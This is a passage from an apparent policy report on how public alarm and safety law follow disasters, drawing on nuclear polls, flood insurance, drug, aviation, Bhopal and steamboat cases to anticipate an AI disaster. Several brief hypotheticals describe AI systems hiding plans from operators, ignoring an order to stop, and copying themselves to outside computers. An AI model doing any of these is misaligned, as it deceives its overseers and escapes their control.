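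The institute has since put several of its most informative questions on public platforms, including Metaculus and Manifold. More people can answer them there, which would help with the tiny samples, and they can revise their answers as AI changes. But the people who choose to answer may be unusually interested in AI, so their average answer could still differ from that of policymakers or the public.

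A forecasting platform can check a forecast that a disaster will happen by 2030. It is much harder to check the same person's estimate of the risk of extinction if that disaster happens. If the disaster never happens, the platform cannot test the estimate. If it does happen, the outcome may not be known until 2100, and no one could reward a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction. Platforms therefore offer little incentive to get the conditional estimate right.

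Most evidence of the superforecasters' skill comes from political questions with deadlines within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades, and little research exists on whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate. They checked whether the probabilities were consistent and had to discard only about 2% of the answers, but consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

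The answers are also old, since both studies had finished by the end of 2023, and they cannot show whether estimates changed after the AI accidents of 2026. A sceptic who considered a disaster almost impossible in 2023 may now expect one, in which case a disaster would change their estimates less. Many of the questions have a deadline of 2030. If one of the hypothetical disasters happens by then, researchers could ask the original participants for new estimates and compare them with their predictions.

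## How far public concern rises after a disaster and how long it lasts

An AI disaster could lead to better laws only if enough people stayed worried while legislators wrote them. Elmore expected much of the public to lose interest before investigators had found the cause. The best evidence on how public concern changes after a disaster comes from polls on nuclear power taken before and after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and from insurance records of what American homeowners do after a flood.

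### Why small accidents can cause great alarm

The number of deaths in an accident is a poor guide to how much it will worry people. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, point out that the radiation from Three Mile Island will probably kill no one. The accident still brought stricter regulation, more public opposition to nuclear power and ruinous costs for the plant's owner. A train crash can kill many people and cause little concern beyond the victims' families and friends.

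The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Perception of risk* (1987) that two factors explained most of the variation in how people rated dozens of hazards. One was dread, which is high when people feel unable to control a hazard and think it could kill many at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings mostly followed annual deaths, while the public's followed dread.

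Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may happen next. They already know roughly how trains crash, so they learn little from another crash. A minor accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that nobody really understands the technology and that worse accidents could follow. People who react this way are roughly estimating the evidence effect. They may get its size wrong, but it is reasonable to worry more about a small, puzzling accident than about a large, familiar one.

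AI has many of the features that cause alarm. It is new, its developers cannot fully explain how it works, and it could harm people who never chose to use it. But how alarmed people were would depend on the type of disaster. Power cuts are familiar, so a grid failure that killed 500 people might worry the public less than an AI system that killed 20 after hiding its plans from its operators. An engineered pandemic would terrify people, but it might not make them more afraid of AI.

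### How alarm spreads

Kasperson and colleagues use "social amplification" to mean the process by which a society makes a risk seem larger or smaller. It starts when someone reports an event. Scientists, officials, journalists and campaigners each pass on some details and leave out others. People then interpret what they hear, compare it with their own values and discuss it with friends and colleagues before deciding whether to accept the risk or act on it. Their decisions have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations, which other people then react to.

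Suppose an AI system cuts the power to several hospitals. The operator calls it a software fault, but an engineer tells a newspaper that the system had ignored an order to stop. Other newspapers lead with that detail. Customers of unrelated AI products ask whether theirs could do the same, and insurers raise their prices, which journalists report as further evidence of danger. By then the public may be reacting more to the engineer's claim than to the power cut.

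Kasperson and colleagues expect alarm to grow when there is more coverage, when the coverage is more dramatic or brings more frightening images to mind, and when people dispute the facts more. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might explode within two days frightened people around the world. Arguments between experts also tend to increase fear, because they make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. A public quarrel about the cause of an AI disaster could therefore increase worry about AI and also make it harder to agree on a remedy.

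Conversation can also add to public concern. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a risk and had each person pass a message on to the next. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially for topics that people dread. Showing people the original information again did not correct this.

Public alarm can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide sales of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. Alarm can even make a technology more dangerous. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdowns and restarts are among the riskiest times in a plant's operation.

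The same process can make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues mention smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in homes, which get much less attention than their death tolls justify. They offer their account as a framework for research and do not claim it can yet predict which accidents will alarm people.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The Harris polling company regularly asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear power plants. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* tracks their answers for nine months after the March 1979 accident.

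| Time of poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the lead of nuclear power's supporters over its opponents fell by 25 points within weeks. Each person in a hundred who changes sides cuts the lead by two points, so the drop could have come from about one American in eight switching from support to opposition. By August, supporters had regained almost three-quarters of the points they had lost. Their lead disappeared again around the time the Kemeny Commission, the official inquiry, released its report, and by January they had regained less than half of the original loss.

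This second drop suggests that a report published seven months after an accident may revive concern without a new accident. That is encouraging for anyone who fears that the public would lose interest before investigators explained an AI disaster.

Opinion about the safety of nuclear plants hardly moved. In October 1978, 64% of Americans called them very safe or somewhat safe, and 67% did in the week after the accident, although fewer chose "very safe". Many people apparently became less supportive of new plants without deciding that existing ones were unsafe. Opposition to new plants also varied by 40 percentage points across twelve questions that linked them to safety, depending on how much reassurance the wording included.

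Support fell much further over the following years. In CBS News polls that Ramana (2011) cites, 69% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants in 1977, 46% after Three Mile Island and 34% after Chernobyl. In another series that Langer Research (2011) describes, support started at 61% in the mid-1970s and reached a low of 19% in May 1986, during the Chernobyl crisis.

The accidents did not necessarily cause the whole decline in support for nuclear power. In October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, a majority of Americans already opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who studied decades of these polls, seems to have given two accounts of the later shift. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he writes that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that a lasting majority became opposed because of Chernobyl. But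 IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports his finding that opposition had already grown strongly in the early 1980s, along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. If the magazine is right, the accidents caused less of the long decline.

In either case the opposition lasted. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants and 26% were in favour. But Americans could oppose new reactors while accepting the ones they had. In an Associated Press poll from about the same time, 45% supported the use of nuclear energy and about a third opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*.

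Concern can also return after it seems to fade. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) describes a Dutch study that surveyed the same people several times. Their attitudes toward nuclear energy worsened after the accident and had eased within six months, but were most hostile at the end of 1987. Over that period, they judged catastrophic consequences increasingly likely and benefits less likely.

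### Fukushima

Public reaction to the Fukushima accident varied widely by country. Poortinga (2013) found that support for nuclear power fell sharply in Japan but barely changed in Britain. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), a survey of 23 countries a few months after the accident, also found little effect on opinion in Britain and the United States. Reactions to the Three Mile Island accident had varied by country too. According to Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*, opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and may have fallen in France.

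In May 2011, the polling company Ipsos asked opponents of nuclear energy whether the Fukushima accident had influenced them. NucNet's *Public Opinion Influenced by Fukushima-Daiichi, Says Global Survey* reports that 66% of opponents in South Korea said events in Japan had decided their view, compared with 10% in Sweden. People are not always good at identifying what shaped their opinions, so these figures may overstate or understate the accident's influence.

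NS Energy reported a later Ipsos poll in which support for nuclear power had risen since April 2011 in 21 of 24 countries and fallen further in Japan, Poland and Spain. The earlier poll took place just after the Fukushima accident, so the comparison shows that support recovered from a low point in most countries, but not whether it returned to its level before the accident.

Studies that question the same people before and after an accident avoid this problem. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the Fukushima accident, and again in October. The accident moderately reduced their acceptance of nuclear power on average, and those who had been most favourable before it tended to remain so. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After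 Fukushima*, found that Swiss newspapers were writing about the benefits of nuclear power again within a year.

Some people changed their minds for longer. In *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) compared answers from 15 months before the Fukushima accident with answers from 20 months after it, and found that some former supporters had become opponents or were undecided. A modest change in average opinion can therefore include a few lasting changes of mind, which may matter more to a campaign than brief alarm among everyone else.

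### What people do after a flood

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) compares flood-insurance purchases across the United States before and after large floods. Insurance costs money, while telling a pollster that you are worried is free, so purchases may be better evidence of concern than poll answers. The federal government sets the price of the insurance and does not raise it when a particular home floods, so a jump in purchases probably means that homeowners think another flood is more likely.

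In the year after a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person in a flooded community was 9% higher than in the year before. The effect then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect it. When a second flood hit the same place, purchases rose and fell in the same way.

Television spread the effect to communities that had not flooded. Those that received the same local channels as a flooded community increased their flood insurance purchases by about a third as much, and the increase lasted six years. The increase was just as large when the flooded community had a different flood history from their own. Homeowners in flooded communities reacted about as much to less costly floods as to more costly ones.

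Gallagher found that flood insurance purchases fit a pattern in which people give recent floods much more weight than older ones. Someone who knew a town's full history would hardly react to one more flood, because it adds very little to decades of records. Residents may forget past floods, or newcomers may replace the residents who remember them. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which supports the second explanation, but communities in counties where many people move in did not react in a clearly different way. Concern in a legislature might fade for both reasons, since some members lose interest and others leave.

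### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how Americans lose interest in social problems, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts may worry about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public. People are then enthusiastic about solving it, until they realise how much the solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged or bored, and a newer problem takes over the news.

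Anthony Downs thought the issue-attention cycle, in which public concern about a problem rises and then fades, was most likely when the problem hurts only a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit many others, and is not exciting enough to hold people's interest. AI could easily meet the first two conditions, since most people would survive a disaster unharmed and many would want to keep using AI. It is less likely to meet the third, because stories about machines escaping human control have entertained people for a century.

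The Harris polls from March to August 1979 fit the cycle fairly well. So does the sociologist Allan Mazur's view, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of news coverage. The flood-insurance figures also fit, except that the decline took much longer than Downs's account of bored audiences would suggest. The cycle does not explain why Dutch attitudes were at their worst 20 months after Chernobyl, or why most Americans still opposed new reactors in 1999.

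Part of the mismatch arises because Downs was writing about attention, while most of the nuclear polls measured opinions. Someone can oppose new reactors for twenty years without thinking about them more than once a year. If concern about AI lasted only as an opinion of this kind, it might be enough to defeat a proposal that voters noticed, such as a new data centre in their town, but it would put little pressure on a legislature to pass a complicated testing law.

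Downs also observed that programmes and agencies created while the public is interested often survive after that interest fades. Gallagher similarly suggests that homeowners might benefit from insurance contracts that renew automatically or last several years, because they would stay insured after their fear had gone. A law or a permanent inspectorate for AI could work the same way, so public concern would need to last only until it was established.

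### Near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. All participants read about the same decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck (a near miss). Ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to those of the successful manager than to those of the one who failed. In a related experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk themselves.

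In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people take fewer precautions after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they see it as one that almost did. After Three Mile Island, some Americans were reassured because the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while others believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

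*Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* found that experience with a major accident can also lower people's sense of threat. They may have imagined something worse beforehand, or they may live far enough away to feel safe.

Public reaction to near misses may depend heavily on whether anyone outside the company involved can examine the records. Suppose an AI company catches one of its systems copying itself to outside computers and shuts it down within an hour. The company would emphasise that its safeguards worked. The incident would become much more frightening if investigators later found that an employee had noticed the copying by chance.

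### What voters reward

Even lasting concern may not lead to prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation for the next one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

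A government would face the same incentive after an AI disaster. Voters would immediately be grateful for compensation to victims and repairs to hospitals, while nobody could identify the people a good testing law had saved. However, the study concerned spending that few voters would have noticed. A prominent law against a frightening technology might bring more political benefit than a stronger levee, particularly if the government passed it while the disaster was still in the news.

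### Prior attitudes and party loyalty

An accident often hardens opinions that people already hold. The share of Americans who said they were neutral about the antinuclear movement fell from 44% in 1978 to 35% three months after Three Mile Island. Sympathy and hostility both grew, though sympathy grew more. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) reports on 790 Swiss people surveyed before and after Fukushima. Trust in the nuclear industry and its regulators fell, but people who had trusted them before the accident were still more likely to trust them afterwards, and trust affected how people judged both the risks and the benefits of nuclear power.

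People who started with very different views can learn the same thing and still disagree without being irrational. Their disagreement becomes a problem when one person believes only the engineers and the other believes only the campaigners.

Party loyalty can influence whom people blame for a disaster. In *Attributing Blame* (2008), Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans to rank seven officials by how much they were at fault for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Participants who were told each official's party tended to blame officials from the opposing party. Participants judged more fairly when they learned what each official's job had involved.

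Americans' views on nuclear power also differed by political ideology. In April 2011, a month after Fukushima, Langer Research found that 74% of liberals opposed building more plants, compared with 60% of moderates and conservatives. The gap between women and men was wider, with 73% of women and 53% of men opposed. These figures cover only opinion after the accident, so they don't show which groups had changed their minds.

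If one political party were closely associated with AI companies when a disaster happened, its supporters might accept the companies' explanation and its opponents might reject it. Average concern could then be very high without producing a majority for any law. Legislators might find it easier to act if the disaster happened before the parties had taken clear positions.

### What to expect after an AI disaster

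The nuclear polls suggest that an AI disaster could turn about one person in eight against further AI development within weeks. Perhaps half to three-quarters of that change would disappear within a year, although an official report or a second accident could bring it back. Opinion might change little in countries far from the disaster. As with flood insurance, fewer people would probably pay for protection or change their habits than would change their opinion, but some of those who did might continue for several years.

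These estimates are rough because they come from very few accidents. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people in the respondents' own country could raise concern much more and for longer. Japan's reaction to Fukushima is probably a better guide to that case than America's.

The comparison could also fail because people use AI themselves. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a coal plant, so a person can oppose nuclear power without giving up anything they would notice. But someone who wants strict limits on AI may have to give up a tool they use at work every day. Kasperson and colleagues observe that direct experience can make people less afraid, as it does with driving. A person who has used an AI model a thousand times without harm may find it hard to believe that a similar system killed anyone, even though safe conversations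 are weak evidence of what an AI system would do in control of a power grid.

However, familiarity did not protect public support for nuclear power. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* compared 42 countries and found that long experience of operating reactors was associated with favourable opinion before the accident and unfavourable opinion after it. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* repeated the analysis with polls from 1996 to 2016 and found that such models explained little, apart from the effect of a country's dependence on nuclear energy. Living in a country with reactors is also a much weaker form of experience than using an AI model every day.

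Users could also react faster than voters. Cheese buyers stopped buying Vacherin without waiting for a new law, and people could cancel an AI subscription in a minute. But they might switch to another company's model instead, or keep using the products they know while opposing the next generation. Similarly, by 1999 most Americans opposed new nuclear reactors, but far fewer objected to the ones already running.

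## Disasters that led to lasting safety rules: medicines, aviation and chemicals

A law can outlast the public concern that produced it. Americans still live under drug and aviation laws that Congress passed after disasters in 1937 and 1956, although few people now remember either event. Cases like these are the best evidence for the hopeful view that people would respond to an AI disaster with lasting safety rules.

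| Disaster | Deaths or injuries | State of reform beforehand | Time to a law | Main requirements of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Bill stalled in Congress for years | 8 months | Evidence that a new drug is safe |
| Thalidomide, mostly Europe, to 1961 | About 10,000 children born with defects | US bill on drug prices and claims lacked support | Under a year | Evidence that a new drug works; control of human trials |
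| Grand Canyon air collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | Government had begun to plan new air traffic control | 26 months | One agency for civil and military air traffic |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | Congress had just moved the other way | 21 months after the second crash | Fuller disclosure to the regulator; tighter control of company certifiers |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | About 3,800 deaths on an official count; other estimates exceed 15,000 | Some US states and cities had disclosure laws | 22 months, in the US | Public data on toxic chemicals; local emergency plans |
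| US steamboat boiler explosions, from 1816 | More than 2,500 deaths by 1848 | Government-funded research from 1830 | 22 years to a weak law, 36 to an effective one | Boiler tests, pressure limits, licensed engineers |

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee did this with a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already used safely as tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, then sent 633 shipments around the country. The mixture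 killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, the American Medical Association's laboratory quickly identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, roughly 40 times as much as patients had drunk. Inspectors could seize the mixture for misleading labelling because the name "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", they would have had no power to seize it.

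A bill to replace the 1906 drug law spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's history. Its supporters and opponents had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but Congress still had not acted. The public outcry pushed Congress to act and to add a section on new drugs, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how an agency that had mainly confiscated adulterated drugs became one that evaluated new ones.

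Congress could have passed a much narrower law that banned diethylene glycol in medicines, which would have prevented very little beyond a repeat of the accident. The general requirement it passed instead also applied to dangers that nobody had thought of in 1938, including a sedative that harmed unborn children. This is evidence against Beckstead's worry that people learn only narrow lessons from disasters, although the lesson was applied only to medicine.

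The 1938 law also seems to have done little to slow the introduction of new drugs. In the 1950s the FDA took about seven months on average to review a drug, and by the end of the decade companies were introducing new ones at a record rate.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative that some doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, were born with severe deformities after their mothers took it (Hooper and Henderson, *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, 2024). The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, its FDA reviewer, had not approved it by late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the danger. Counts of affected American babies range from 10 to 17.

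People disagree about how much credit Kelsey deserves. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, attributes the American escape to luck, dedication and courage. Hooper and Henderson repeat a former colleague's claim that Kelsey had lost part of the application and asked for more information partly to hide this. In either case, the 1938 law mattered because without it the manufacturer would not have needed her permission.

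However, the law still let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way. About 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 reported as pregnant. Their doctors had no legal duty to tell them it was experimental.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his main complaints were that companies charged too much and exaggerated what their products could do. His bill lacked support until the news about thalidomide. President Kennedy then went from opposing the bill to calling it too weak within a few weeks, according to Hooper and Henderson. Congress passed a revised version unanimously, and Kennedy signed it in October 1962. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, adds that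 legislators had removed most of the measures meant to lower prices.

The new law's best-known requirement, that companies prove a drug works, had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it was unsafe, and the FDA had been able to reject unsafe drugs since 1938. Hooper and Henderson therefore accuse Kefauver of using the tragedy to pass a law that had "almost nothing to do" with it.

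The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments made companies submit plans for human trials to the FDA, and the rules for those trials required patients' consent. These measures dealt directly with drug trials, through which most of the affected American women had obtained thalidomide. Congress also ended the rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA failed to object in time.

Better tests might not have revealed the danger. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in the rats and mice that laboratories use most, according to *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, which calls the 1962 law a product of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". Hooper and Henderson cite two drug researchers who think thalidomide would have passed even the new tests. If so, the law would have reduced the number of pregnant women who took the drug during trials but would not have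 stopped its eventual sale.

### The cost in new drugs

The 1962 law has had more critics than any other in the table. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single active formula that nobody has sold before.

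The number might have fallen without the law, so Peltzman built a model of what companies would otherwise have done. He assumed that they want more drugs available when the market is growing, and he measured the market by prescriptions and by spending on doctors. In data from 1948 to 1962, companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year:

New drugs this year ≈ 0.67 × (drugs companies want available − drugs already available)

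In Peltzman's model, if companies wanted 60 more drugs than they had, they would introduce about 40 that year. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the 1962 drug law.

He also estimated how this affected consumers. According to Seidman's summary, patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because of missing drugs and information, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. The net loss was like a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

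FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. Peltzman answered that their list was subjective and that an unpublished version did show a decline. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who held hearings on the criticism in 1973, repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans were being denied. Peltzman reasonably replied that he was not a pharmacologist and that many of the lost drugs had never been invented, but his answer shows how hard it is to defend benefits that nobody has seen.

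A better objection is that Peltzman blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Scientists may have already made the easiest discoveries, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate anyway. Thalidomide could also have made companies and doctors more cautious without any law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that fewer risky drugs would have entered trials even if the FDA had done nothing.

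Grabowski and colleagues separated these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which tightened its rules less during the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline, which should understate the American law's effect on costs. Even so, their main estimate is that the law multiplied the research cost of each new drug by 2.3. The estimate was 1.86 when they measured regulation by the length of FDA reviews instead.

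At those costs, the same research budget would produce 46% to 57% fewer new drugs. So Grabowski and colleagues had good reason to criticise Peltzman's method, but their own also implies that the law had a very large effect. Its main weakness is that their British data cover only two years before 1962.

### What the 1962 law achieved

Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. The best evidence that many older drugs did less than claimed comes from a review required by the law. Expert panels examined about 3,400 formulations approved between 1938 and 1962 and found only 12% effective for everything their makers claimed, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

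A drug could fail to do one thing its maker claimed and still do another, so this does not mean that 88% of the drugs were useless. Peltzman used different expert ratings, which suggested that under 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law. Both findings can be true if companies sold mostly useful drugs but exaggerated what they were good for. In that case, the law's main benefit would have been more accurate information for doctors.

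The law also changed how researchers test medicines. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, say it laid the groundwork for modern clinical trials, which proceed in phases. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a conference reply to Peltzman, argues that cheap, poor trials would drive out good ones if nobody enforced a standard, because companies that ran rigorous trials would have higher costs and doctors would struggle to tell the results apart. Peltzman's estimate gives little weight to the benefit of enforcing a standard because it relies on what doctors and patients chose to buy.

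There is little evidence on whether the law made medicines safer. Peltzman concluded that it had so far neither produced significant safety benefits nor held back any extraordinary new treatment. Seidman calls this part of his analysis highly speculative, because nobody knows how many drug disasters would have happened without the law. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that Britain had suffered little from approving drugs faster and had gained useful medicines earlier.

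Wardell's work had some effect. According to Seidman, one sceptical FDA official had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers began removing such bottlenecks in 1970, and Wardell told Congress in 1974 that the FDA had improved markedly.

But regulators still had a stronger incentive to avoid approving bad drugs than to approve good ones. An FDA commissioner of the time said Congress had often held hearings to criticise an approval, but he could find none about a failure to approve. Patients harmed by a drug can testify, but people who die because a drug was never developed usually don't know that this is the reason. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic study, estimates that the quick approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, so slow approval can still do great harm.

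People's view of a similar slowdown in AI would depend on how dangerous they thought AI was. The 1962 law shows that legislators can greatly slow a profitable industry after a disaster. But American drug companies did more of their research abroad in the 1970s, and AI companies might also move to countries with weaker rules.

### Air collisions and independent investigators

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for avoiding other aircraft. An air traffic controller had learned that they would cross the same area at the same height and time, but he had no duty to warn them.

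The government already knew that its system could not cope with faster and more numerous aircraft, and four months earlier President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan a new one. Congress created a temporary board to modernise air navigation in 1957, but it passed the main reform only after two more collisions between airliners and military jets killed 61 people in spring 1958. A senator introduced the bill for the Federal Aviation Act the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed it three months later. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and put it in charge of both civil and military air traffic.

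Flying has since become far safer, only partly because of the law. Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and radar, better training and automatic collision warnings have also helped.

Independent accident investigation also contributed to aviation safety. The FAA runs air traffic control and certifies aircraft, so its own mistakes can contribute to a crash. A separate body investigates crashes, and since 1967 that body has been the National Transportation Safety Board. It cannot make rules, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the FAA has to respond to them. Lawyers cannot use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist its conclusions.

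Investigators learn from near misses too. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their instructions, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots of any airline can report such events.

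Even this system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 one of the planes crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led automatic software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual. FAA staff estimated that about 15 more planes might crash over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The plane did not return to service in the United States for 20 months.

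Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law that encouraged the FAA to let manufacturers do more of their own certification work. Congress partly reversed this policy in December 2020. A new law required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical software and gave the agency more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf.

Fatal crashes are so rare that it is too early to judge the 2020 law by crash statistics. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight after workers failed to refit its bolts. Nobody died, but investigators criticised Boeing's manufacturing and the FAA's oversight. The law mainly addressed how the FAA approves designs, so a factory mistake could still go undetected.

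### Bhopal and the right to know

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The state government later confirmed about 3,800 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. The company blamed sabotage by a worker and critics blamed neglected safety equipment, but neither disputed that gas from the plant had killed people.

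After the Bhopal disaster, Americans learned that Union Carbide made the same chemical in West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of another chemical at that plant sent more than 100 people to hospital. Several states and cities had already passed laws that gave workers or residents a right to know about dangerous chemicals. Congress could copy these laws and attach its own version to a large toxic waste law it was already renewing.

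The 1986 Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act required factories to report the dangerous chemicals they stored and released. Local committees had to plan for accidents, and the public could see how much pollution each factory emitted. Although the law did not require factories to use safer chemicals or equipment, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half over about ten years, perhaps because managers disliked seeing their company near the top of a published ranking. Companies estimated their own releases, so some of the fall may reflect changes in their methods.

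The disclosure law cost little and was easy to pass, but it mostly tracked routine pollution rather than explosions and sudden leaks. Congress did not require large chemical plants to have accident-prevention programmes until 1990. A law that made AI companies publish test results might similarly embarrass the worst performers, but it would do little about a danger that the tests missed.

### Steamboats

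Steamboat boilers began to explode on American rivers in the 1810s. The government counted 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people, or about 11 per explosion. Newspapers described many of them in gruesome detail.

Some people blamed the explosions on careless engineers or weak metal, and others thought that a mysterious explosive gas formed inside the boiler. In 1830 the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find the cause. Its experimenters ruled out several popular theories and recommended regulation in 1836.

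Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion at Cincinnati killed more than 100 people. It required inspections but set no technical standard for a safe boiler. Judges appointed the inspectors, who didn't have to pass a competence test and collected their fees from the boats' owners. Explosions continued. In 1852 Congress finally required pressure tests and licences for engineers, limited steam pressure and created an organised inspection service. Deaths from explosions then fell sharply, though not permanently. In 1865 the boilers of the overcrowded *Sultana* exploded, and more than 1,100 people died.

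Many legislators had doubted that the federal government could regulate private boats, and there was no agency to enforce or improve a law. The slow response is a warning for AI. The country survived 36 years of river accidents, but if a first law on AI failed, there might be much less time to pass a second.

### What the successful cases share

In most of these cases, investigators could establish the physical cause. Chemists could test a bottle of elixir, and doctors could compare mothers who had taken thalidomide with those who had not. The steamboat law took longest partly because, 20 years after the first explosions, people were still arguing about whether gas in the boilers caused them.

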